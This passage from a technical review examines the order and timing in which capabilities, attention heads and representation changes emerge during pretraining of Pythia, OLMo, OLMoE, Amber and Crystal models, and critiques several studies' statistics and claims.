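| exceeds 0.8 at three checkpoints in a row | 36 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
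| reaches 50% of the model's best | 36 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| reaches 80% of the model's best | 36 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

(The different number of pairs hardly matters. Without Pythia 2.8B, the mean in the first row would be 0.82.)

Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 13B have the lowest correlation under both relative criteria (0.09 and 0.08), too close to zero to show that their task orders are related. With a fixed score of 0.5, their correlation is 0.72.

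Liu and colleagues suggest that the relative criteria mark different things in weak and strong models. A weak model can reach half of its own best score early without being able to do the task. A fixed score well above chance marks the point where the model can do it, which they think may be when a circuit for the task forms. They add that a stronger model might never meet the relative criterion, but that can't be right, because any model that reaches its best score has also reached every fraction of it.

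If differences in strength were the main cause, switching to a relative criterion should only slightly lower the correlations between models of similar strength. The appendix allows a rough check of this, using size as a proxy for strength. The table below averages the published correlations for the nine models that appear in every analysis. "Similar size" means both models have fewer than 2 billion parameters or both have at least 7 billion.

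| Pairs | Exceeds 0.5 | Exceeds 0.8 | 50% of best | 80% of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar size (18) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Different size (18) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

When the criterion changes from a score of 0.5 to 50% of the best score, pairs of models similar in size lose about as much agreement as other pairs. The correlation between OLMo 2 7B and 13B, both strong models from the same developer, falls from 0.87 to 0.56. A gap in strength therefore doesn't explain the general drop, though it may explain why Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 13B agree least.

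Part of the drop may come from tasks that a model never really learns. Under a fixed score, these tasks all go in the final bucket, but a relative criterion can give one an emergence date because of a single lucky answer. If a model's best result on a 178-question test is one correct answer, the task counts as emerging at whichever checkpoint produced it. These dates are close to random, so they would lower the correlation even if the models agreed perfectly on the order of the tasks they did learn.

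Noise of this kind should affect the weakest models most, yet the correlations between the three Pythia models fall least under the 50% criterion, from an average of 0.88 to 0.81. The average between the three OLMo 2 models falls from 0.86 to 0.53. Perhaps the Pythia models score exactly zero on many tasks, which would again tie those tasks in the ranking, but we can't tell from the published correlations. A better test would repeat the relative analysis using only tasks on which both models end well above chance.

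A model can also meet the absolute criteria by guessing. Liu and colleagues write that their absolute thresholds are above chance for all tasks, but three of the logic tasks have only 12 true-or-false questions each. A model that guesses will score above 0.5 on such a task about 39% of the time and above 0.8 about 2% of the time. So under the 0.5 criterion, these tasks can count as having emerged when the model learns to answer "True" or "False", before it can do any logic. The 0.8 criterion is therefore safer, even though 0.5 gives a higher average correlation.

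The results support a shared order in which tasks reach a fixed standard, but give much less support for a shared order in which they approach their final level.

### Model size and model family

The order in which tasks emerge in OLMo 2 1B correlates more strongly with the order in Pythia 1.4B (0.92) than with the order in OLMo 2 13B (0.72), even though OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1.4B have different developers, training corpora and tokenizers. Over all 45 pairs of models, the average correlation is 0.82 within families and 0.81 between them, so being in the same family makes almost no difference.

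Size matters more, at least with a threshold of 0.8. Models of similar size have an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for models of different size. There are exceptions, such as Pythia 2.8B, which correlates much more strongly with Pythia 12B (0.91) than with Pythia 1.4B (0.77).

The final bucket probably accounts for much of the size effect, because small models tend to fail the same tasks. If two models fail the same 45 of the 91 tasks and learn the other 46 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be 0.85. A large model and a small one share fewer failures, so the final bucket raises their correlation less.

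Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 removes some tasks from the bucket and shrinks the difference between the two kinds of pair from 0.13 to 0.05. OLMo 2 1B then agrees about as well with the four 7-billion-parameter models (0.89 to 0.93) as with Pythia 1.4B (0.91). This suggests that size mostly affects which tasks a model can master by the end of the tested period, and less the order in which it learns them.

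Liu and colleagues don't report how many tasks each model fails to learn, but the number is probably large for the smallest. *Logic Before Language* tested four models on tasks from the same suite. Each model had 254 million parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text. Only 17 of the tasks reached 80% accuracy in any of the four models.

Large models also fail some of the same tasks. Twelve composite tasks require a reversed string as the answer, and accuracy on these stays at zero through most runs. If two models failed those 12 tasks and no others, a correlation of 0.81 over all 91 tasks would correspond to about 0.71 over the remaining 79. That is still clear evidence of a shared order, but weaker than 0.81 suggests.

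The appendix correlations also give some tasks extra weight. They cover 93 to 107 tasks per pair of models, more than the 91 in the suite. The comparison of OLMo 2 1B and Amber covers 107 tasks, and the appendix plots 107 learning curves for each of these models. Some of these curves appear to be combined scores, such as one for all the logic tasks, plotted alongside the individual tasks.

### Amber and Crystal

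Liu and colleagues included Amber and Crystal to see whether the data mixture changes the order. Crystal's data contains much more code than Amber's, so their data mixtures differ more than the two English corpora that Michaelov and colleagues compared.

Amber and Crystal have a correlation of 0.87 under the main criterion, about the same as the average for two large models. Crystal correlates more strongly with OLMo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B (0.92 each), while Amber's closest match is Pythia 12B (0.90). Since Amber and Crystal also differ in learning rate and normalization, their high correlation shows that the order stays similar despite all of these differences combined.

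This doesn't rule out an effect of code on the order, because the suite has no programming tasks such as closing brackets. The tasks closest to code are string operations such as reversing a word or changing its case.

Under the relative criteria, the correlation between Amber and Crystal is 0.49 or 0.63. If the data mixture affects how high a model eventually scores on a task, it would also affect when the model reaches a fraction of that score.

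### Composite tasks and their components

The second part of the hypothesis is that a model learns the components of a composite task no later than the composite itself. Liu and colleagues found this order in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases, the composite emerged before one of its two components (a "weak inversion"), and in the other 3 it emerged before both (a "strong inversion"). They don't explain how 38 composites produce 76 cases.

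A tie counts in favour of the hypothesis, so a composite that never emerges can't contradict it. This applies to most of the 12 composites that require a reversed string. If those 12 make up the same share of the 76 cases as they do of the suite's composites, and none emerged, they would account for 24 of the 54 successes. The other composites would then have followed the predicted order in 30 of 52 cases, or 58%.

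Even 58% is better than chance. If a composite and its two components emerged in random order, without ties, the composite would come last a third of the time and first a third of the time. It came first in only 3 cases.

Some inversions probably result from test design. All three strong inversions involve naming a first letter. The simple version gives the model a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", where the correct answer is "t", while the composites give it a single word, such as "AFGHANISTAN", where the correct answer is "a". The simple version may therefore be harder than the step it is supposed to represent in the composites.

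Other composites have shortcuts. In one, the model must reverse "Afghanistan" and give the last letter of the result. The answer is the first letter of the original word, so the model doesn't need to reverse anything.

In *Coupled Scaling*, Wang (2026) reanalysed four of the released training trajectories to test whether the links between composites and components affect the order in which they emerge. A composite may emerge after its components only because it is harder than most simple tasks. For each composite, Wang compared how often pairs of models agreed on its order relative to simple tasks that are its components with how often they agreed on its order relative to simple tasks that aren't.

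| Point that stands for a task's emergence | Task set | Extra agreement for components | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest rise in the curve | Main | -0.07 | -0.18 to 0.03 |
| Steepest rise in the curve | Alternative | -0.10 | -0.23 to -0.01 |
| Area under the curve | Main | +0.03 | -0.04 to 0.09 |
| Area under the curve | Alternative | +0.08 | -0.03 to 0.21 |

If composite tasks depended on their components, the models should have agreed more about the order of composite-component pairs. They agreed slightly more when measured by area under the curve but slightly less by steepest rise, and three of the four ranges for the difference include zero. A simpler comparison, with pairs of unrelated simple tasks, had supported the hypothesis on every measure, but it does not separate the effect of dependency from that of difficulty.

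Wang had only four trajectories from three families and treats the result as descriptive, partly because the comparison doesn't control for the difficulty or format of the simple tasks. The result is consistent with the models' agreement on the overall order, but it weakens the case that composition explains that order, since learning easy tasks before hard ones would produce much the same pattern.

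### Predicting a learning curve from internal states

Liu and colleagues also tested whether tasks that a model represents in similar ways have similar learning curves. For each task, they averaged the model's internal state as it started to answer, using only prompts that it answered correctly. For OLMo 2 13B, they used the outputs of selected attention heads instead. They then left out one composite at a time and predicted its learning curve from those of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose averages were more similar to its own.

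The predicted and actual curves had an average squared correlation of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. The average error in accuracy was between 0.07 and 0.20. Predicting from simple tasks alone increased the error in every model, by 0.135 on average. This suggests that composite tasks share something that their components lack.

A squared correlation measures whether two curves have the same shape and ignores differences in height. When the predictions for OLMo 2 13B used only simple tasks, the squared correlation rose from 0.84 to 0.86, even though the average error more than doubled, from 0.10 to 0.24. Most learning curves rise, so even unrelated ones tend to correlate. The results would be more convincing if the study reported a baseline for comparison, such as the average of all the other curves.

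The predictions are also limited to one run. They use the accuracies of other tasks at the same checkpoints of the same model, so they can't show when a task will emerge in a different family.

### Was order more consistent than timing?

Liu and colleagues don't calculate how much the absolute times vary between models, so the study shows considerable agreement on order but doesn't show that order is more robust than timing. Without repeated seeds, it also can't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between families.

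*Logic Before Language* shows how far dates can move in a more controlled setting. Its four models shared an architecture, a tokenizer and a web corpus, but three of them first trained on artificial data. The one that started with logical derivations reached an average accuracy of 80% on the 17 tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the model with no artificial data. (That figure depends on the criterion as well. The model with no artificial data finished at 77.3%, so either it passed 80% and fell back, or the 36 billion tokens are counted from the end of its run.)

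The data for a direct comparison of order and timing may already be public. The research group's *elemental tasks* page on Hugging Face lists a dataset of model trajectories. A researcher could use it to make the fair comparison described earlier, limited to tasks that both models in a pair learned.

The early dates would be too coarse for this. With checkpoints 50 billion tokens apart, a task dated to 100 billion tokens could have emerged anywhere between 50 and 100 billion, so its date is uncertain by a factor of two. Some runs have denser public checkpoints for part of training, including the first 37,000 updates of the OLMo 2 1B rerun, so researchers could narrow some of these dates without training new models.

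## The order in which attention heads form in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

Researchers can tell when an attention head forms without grading the model's answers, because the tokens the head attends to show its function. Early work focused more on when heads form than on their order, and found that the same kinds of head form after similar numbers of training tokens in models of very different sizes.

### Similar dates across model sizes

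*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) analysed 34 transformers during training. It measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th token of a passage, which shows how much a model gains from extra context. In models with more than one layer, this drop grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed level. Induction heads formed over the same period.

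The window was similar for models of different sizes, but a change of architecture could move it. An induction head normally relies on another head in an earlier layer, which passes each token information about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single head could use the preceding token directly. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models, which otherwise never develop much of it, and it appeared earlier in deeper models. Changing the data mattered less. Some small models trained on a different dataset developed in the same way. (The large models had only about 15 checkpoints each, so their dates are rough.)

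Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, dated four kinds of head in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters:

- Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models.
- Successor heads, which promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", emerged at about the same time.
- Name-mover heads, which copy the right person's name into the answer, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens.
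- Copy-suppression heads, which make repeated words less likely, emerged over a similar period but at varying speeds.

The models learned the related tasks at about the same time as the heads formed, or just after. Above a certain size, larger models did not learn them sooner. For example, the two largest Pythia models learned indirect object identification at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter one.

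He et al. point out that some of these head scores are measured through the model's readout. Pythia's readout is still reorganizing at 2 billion tokens, so a head's emergence date in that period may partly reflect changes in the readout rather than in the head.

These results show that model size has little effect on when heads form, but not that heads would form at the same point in another family. All sizes of Pythia share their data, tokenizer and batch size, so a head that forms at 2 billion tokens in every size also forms after about 1,000 updates, after the same documents, and during the same learning-rate warm-up. Any of these could determine when it forms. If induction heads needed 1,000 updates in every model, they would form at 4.2 billion tokens in OLMoE, which uses twice as many tokens per update. If they needed a certain number of repeated phrases, the token count would depend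 on the corpus.

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from one model family whether their results generalise. They left out OLMo because checkpoints were missing at the time. They suggest that models of different sizes learn the tasks at about the same time because they train on the same data and so encounter each skill equally often. If that is right, a different corpus should change when the models learn the tasks. Aoyama (2026) cites the 2022 work for the claim that induction heads form very early regardless of model size.

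### One test on three models

In a June 2026 preprint, Xu applied the same test to one training run each of three models from two developers: Pythia 1B, the July 2024 release of OLMo 1B, and OLMoE 1B-7B. The abstract gives ten checkpoints per model, but the limitations section gives eight for OLMoE.

The test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. Each sequence contains a pair of tokens, A and B, and ends with a second A. Xu measures how much attention each head pays from the second A to a particular target, relative to a baseline for the other positions. This ratio is the head's selectivity. The target depends on the kind of head:

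- For an induction head, it is the B that followed the first A.
- For a duplicate-token head, it is the first A.
- For a previous-token head, it is the token just before the second A.
- For a self head, it is the second A itself.
- For a sink, it is the first token of the sequence.

To count toward the milestones below, an induction head needs a selectivity of at least 50, and the other kinds of head need at least 30. In a 256-token sequence, a selectivity of 30 corresponds to roughly a tenth of the head's attention, so a head can count as a sink well before it places most of its attention on the first token.

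Xu dates each milestone to the first checkpoint that meets it. The table also lists the previous checkpoint, since the milestone could have occurred at any point between the two. Dates are in billions of tokens.

| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 induction heads | 1.1 to 6 | 10 to 23 | up to 20 |
| At least 30 self heads | 1.1 to 6 | 23 to 52 | up to 20 |
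| At least 30 previous-token heads | 1.1 to 6 | 52 to 117 | up to 20 |
| 10% of heads are sinks | 1.1 to 6 | 117 to 264 | 20 to 41 |
| 30% of heads are sinks | 21 to 80 | 117 to 264 | 41 to 104 |
| 50% of heads are sinks | 80 to 300 | 117 to 264 | 104 to 419 |
| 70% of heads are sinks | not reached | 117 to 264 | 838 to 1,677 |

In all three models, the first three induction heads form before half of all heads become sinks. The order is clear despite the sparse checkpoints, because the two events are far apart and their intervals don't overlap in any model. The second event happens at least 5 times as late as the first in OLMo and OLMoE, and about 13 times as late in Pythia.

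Xu describes the gap as 11.5-fold in OLMo and 21-fold in OLMoE, but these figures assume that each milestone was reached exactly at the first checkpoint that meets it. Given the spacing of the checkpoints, the gap in OLMo could be anywhere from 5-fold to 26-fold. The gap in OLMoE has no known upper limit, because its induction heads could have formed at any time before 20 billion tokens.

Comparisons of dates between models are less certain. OLMo needed at least 1.6 times as many tokens as Pythia to reach three induction heads. But the intervals for when half of all heads had become sinks overlap across the three models, so the recorded dates of 300, 264 and 419 billion tokens don't show which model got there first.

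Changing the threshold can also shift a date considerably. In the table, OLMoE reaches 70% sinks at 1,677 billion tokens, but the share was already 69.9% at 838 billion. Lowering the threshold by a tenth of a percentage point would halve the recorded token count.

Denser checkpoints would narrow many of these intervals. In a separate check at Pythia's 1,000th update, Xu found a head with an induction selectivity of 125, so Pythia's first induction head forms between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. That is close to what Tigges and colleagues found. For OLMo, AI2 announced a checkpoint every 1,000 updates in its *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024). If AI2 published all of them, 69 lie between the two checkpoints Xu used to date the rise in sinks.

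### The first model depends on the clock

How the three models rank by Xu's recorded dates for sinks depends on the clock.

| Event | Model | Tokens | Updates | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sinks | Pythia 1B | 6 billion | 3,000 | 2.1% |
| First sinks | OLMo 1B | 10 billion | 5,000 | 0.33% |
| First sinks | OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 5,000 | 0.39% |
| Half of heads are sinks | Pythia 1B | 300 billion | 143,000 | 100% |
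| Half of heads are sinks | OLMo 1B | 264 billion | 126,000 | 8.7% |
| Half of heads are sinks | OLMoE 1B-7B | 419 billion | 100,000 | 8.2% |

Attention sinks first appear after fewer tokens in Pythia than in OLMo or OLMoE, but later as a share of the training run, because OLMo's run is about 10 times as long as Pythia's and OLMoE's is 17 times as long. Xu writes that sinks first appear at a later token count in Pythia than in the other two models, but the recorded token counts show the opposite.

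OLMoE takes more tokens but fewer updates than Pythia and OLMo for half of its heads to become attention sinks, because each of its updates covers twice as many tokens.

The dates of the first sinks are also doubtful. Xu puts OLMo's first sink at 10 billion tokens, but reports elsewhere that the share of heads that were sinks stayed at 0% through 52 billion. These can't both be right, because Xu also finds that heads that become sinks stay sinks. If OLMo's first sink appeared between 52 and 117 billion tokens, OLMo would be the last of the three to form one, measured in tokens. OLMoE's date is only an upper limit, because about 9 of its heads were already sinks at its first public checkpoint. Its first sink could have formed before Pythia's.

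### "Three different orderings"

The data don't show that induction, previous-token and self heads reach their milestones in a different order in each of the three models, as Xu claims. In Pythia, all three milestones fall between the same two checkpoints, and in OLMoE, all three were already met at the first checkpoint. The data for these two models are compatible with any order, so all three models could share one.

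In OLMo, induction heads form first, then self heads, then previous-token heads. The Pythia and OLMoE checkpoints don't show the order of any two of these events, so both models could have followed the same order as OLMo.

The 30-head milestone is also a larger share of the heads in Pythia 1B (23% of 128) than in OLMo 1B and OLMoE (12% of 256 each). This makes it easier for OLMo to reach than for Pythia, yet OLMo reached it later. Requiring 23% of heads in every model would raise OLMo's threshold to 60 heads, which could only delay its milestones further. It could also change the order of OLMo's self and previous-token milestones, if the number of one kind of head grew faster than the other after reaching 30.

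A milestone of 30 heads also provides little evidence about which heads must form before others. OLMo reaches its induction milestone first, although induction heads usually depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. This order is compatible with the dependency because the induction milestone needs only 3 heads and the previous-token milestone needs 30, so a few previous-token heads could have formed before any induction head. Testing the dependency would require dating the first head of each kind at closely spaced checkpoints.

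### OLMo's corpus

Xu uses Pythia and OLMo to compare corpora, and uses OLMo and OLMoE, which Xu treats as sharing a corpus, DCLM, to compare architectures. But OLMo's model card shows that OLMo and OLMoE had different corpora. AI2 trained the July 2024 release of OLMo on Dolma 1.7, with a higher-quality subset of Dolma for the final annealing phase. OLMoE's corpus is OLMoE-mix-0924.

The correction matters most for Xu's claim about how sinks spread. The share of heads that are sinks jumps from 7% to 70% between two sampled checkpoints in OLMo, but rises more gradually in OLMoE. Xu attributes the difference to OLMoE's mixture-of-experts design, but the two models also differ in corpus and in tokens per update. Any of these differences, or the random seed, could be the cause.

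Pythia and OLMo also differ in more than their corpus. OLMo has twice as many heads, and its context length is 4,096 tokens compared with Pythia's 2,048. Both use the same number of tokens per update, so the formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads would form slightly earlier in OLMo because its sequences are longer. They formed later, so some other difference probably outweighed the effect of batch size and context length, possibly the corpus, the learning rate or other details of the architecture.

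Xu's description of the models as DCLM-trained is therefore wrong for OLMo, but this doesn't affect the finding that induction heads form before sinks spread within each model.

### Order within the network

Xu also reports that the two lowest layers, 0 and 1, have no sinks at any checkpoint in any of the three models. The first sinks form in layers 6 to 8 and 10 to 14 of Pythia, layer 4 of OLMo, and layers 7 to 10, 12 and 13 of OLMoE. Layer 2 never acquires a sink in Pythia and acquires one in OLMoE only at about 2.5 trillion tokens.

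Xu concludes that sinks start in the middle of the network and spread outward, with the layers just above the lowest two among the last to acquire them. The OLMo figures support the start of this sequence more than the end. At 117 billion tokens, only layers 3, 4 and 5 have sinks. By 264 billion, layers 2 and 6 to 15 have them too. Only checkpoints between these two could show whether layer 2 acquired sinks later than the ten higher layers. The shared result is that layers 0 and 1 never acquire sinks and layer 2 is not among the first to do so.

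Changes within a single head can also be ordered. Xu measures roughly how many independent directions a head's output uses across the test sequences. In all ten induction heads sampled from the finished models, this number had already risen by the checkpoint where the head's selectivity reached 50. In Pythia's strongest induction head, the number rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head's selectivity was still below 4 at 1.1 billion tokens but had reached 172 by 6.3 billion.

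The "at or before" rule is hard to break with so few checkpoints because it allows ties. Some of OLMoE's induction heads had already passed at its first checkpoint, where the two changes can only be tied. The 12-fold lead in tokens that Xu reports for the Pythia head is an upper estimate. If this was the head that scored 125 at update 1,000, the lead is about 4-fold.

### The heads change but the function remains

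The heads that perform induction late in training are mostly not the ones that performed it first. Xu compared the induction heads at the first checkpoint where any head qualified as one with those at the last checkpoint. The overlap, meaning the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE.

In Pythia and OLMoE, strong heads lost their role. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads had selectivities of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. Another head rose from 25 to 165. In OLMo, according to Xu, heads only joined. (That is hard to reconcile with the other OLMo figures, which give three heads at 23 billion tokens and three at the end, one of which passed only at the last checkpoint.)

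Tigges and colleagues found similar changes in Pythia 160M. One head became a name-mover at about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main successor head lost its role just as another head took it up. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable.

The researchers also tested whether Pythia's method for identifying an indirect object stayed the same during training. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the answer. The researchers disabled the connections for each step at successive checkpoints and measured how much the answers depended on them. Each step remained important even when different heads performed it. A function can therefore keep its place in the emergence order while the heads that perform it change.

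Xu's evidence that the function persists is weaker. When the early induction heads that later faded first formed, removing them lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points, so accuracy at that time must have been at least 10%. By the end of training, accuracy was only about 4% to 5% with all heads in place. The models had therefore become worse at this artificial test, although Xu describes the capability as stable.

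Whether heads were still useful after their induction pattern faded depended on what they became. Pythia's became attention sinks, and removing them at the end of training did no harm. OLMoE's two strongest became duplicate-token heads. Removing one of these still lowered performance by 3.1 percentage points, probably because induction involves finding the earlier occurrence of the current token. Counting heads with the induction pattern therefore misses some that contribute to induction.

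#### Which heads to date

Turnover also affects when induction seems to emerge. The date is early if we count any head that passes the induction test at the time, but much later if we trace the finished model's induction heads backward, because some of them only become induction heads late in training. The table gives Xu's recorded dates in billions of tokens.

| Event | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
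|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 heads pass as induction heads | 6 | 23 | 20 |
| Half of all heads are sinks | 300 | 264 | 419 |
| Every induction head of the finished model has passed | 80 | 3,048 | 1,677 |

Induction comes before the spread of sinks in all three models under the first definition, but only in Pythia under the last; in OLMo and OLMoE it then comes after. The checkpoints are close enough together to establish both results, so whether the families share an order depends on the definition. The first definition is better for dating a function, since the model can perform induction long before the final set of heads is complete. In OLMo, the late date also depends on a single head whose final selectivity was 56, barely above the threshold.

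### The geometry of internal states

Other comparisons of Pythia and OLMo 2 track properties of the whole model. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, collected a model's internal states at the last token of many passages and measured how many directions the states vary in. Their measure is the effective rank:

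effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4.

In both families, the effective rank falls, rises, then falls again. The first fall coincides with the learning-rate warm-up, so its timing probably depends on the schedule the developers chose. The main text compares the order of the phases, and only the plots show when they occur.

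Rises and falls in a measure have to alternate, so the shared order means only that the runs agree on the direction of the first change and the number of turns. Even the number of turns may differ, because OLMo 2 7B shows signs of another rise and fall late in its run of about 4 trillion tokens. Pythia's run may have been too short for these to appear.

Theory gives reasons to expect the same sequence in other language models. Li, Agrawal and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a small mathematical model where some tokens were more common than others and the internal state had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. When they removed either condition, the final fall disappeared. Public language models generally meet both conditions, whatever their corpus or tokenizer.

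*Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how much information the internal states carry about the text. In OLMo 2 7B, this information first grew and then slowly shrank. Models below 7 billion parameters compressed it poorly late in training. Effective rank, by contrast, showed all three phases even in models below 1 billion parameters, so whether a study finds a final compression phase in a small model depends on the measure.

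### Changes in the readout

He et al. compared the readouts of Pythia and OLMo 2 7B. They split each readout into shared features, each of which raises or lowers the scores of a group of tokens together, and looked for the period when several kinds of change in these features coincided. The token counts below are calculated from the number of updates.

| Clock | Pythia | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 later by a factor of |
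|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 512 to 1,600 | 9,000 to 28,000 | about 18 |
| Tokens | 1.1 to 3.4 billion | 38 to 117 billion | about 35 |
| Share of the main run | 0.4% to 1.1% | 1% to 3% | about 3 |

The two families' timing is closest here when measured as a share of the training run. For the spread of attention sinks, however, Pythia and OLMo were close when measured in tokens but far apart as a share of the run.

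The date for OLMo 2 is also uncertain. Pythia's period of change was distinguishable from chance at all three sizes tested (p = 0.005 to 0.04), but OLMo 2's was not (p = 0.12). OLMo 2's readout also grew more gradually than Pythia's. Most of OLMo 2's features emerged late, while nearly all of those in the similarly sized Pythia 6.9B lasted through training.

A lack of early checkpoints can distort this kind of comparison. In Pythia 1B, 24% of features peaked early and then faded, but the figure dropped to 0.02% when the researchers left out the checkpoints before update 256. OLMo 2 7B has few public checkpoints from the start of training, so some features that faded early may be missing from its results.

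A family's training recipe can also change the timing. In small models, each fourfold increase in the readout's learning rate halved the number of updates before the typical feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. Halving the warm-up length made no difference at the checkpoints tested.

He and colleagues tested the lag between internal states and outputs on subject-verb agreement only in Pythia 1B and 6.9B, so their result doesn't yet compare model families. Ai2's rerun of OLMo 2 1B would allow the same test on a second family.
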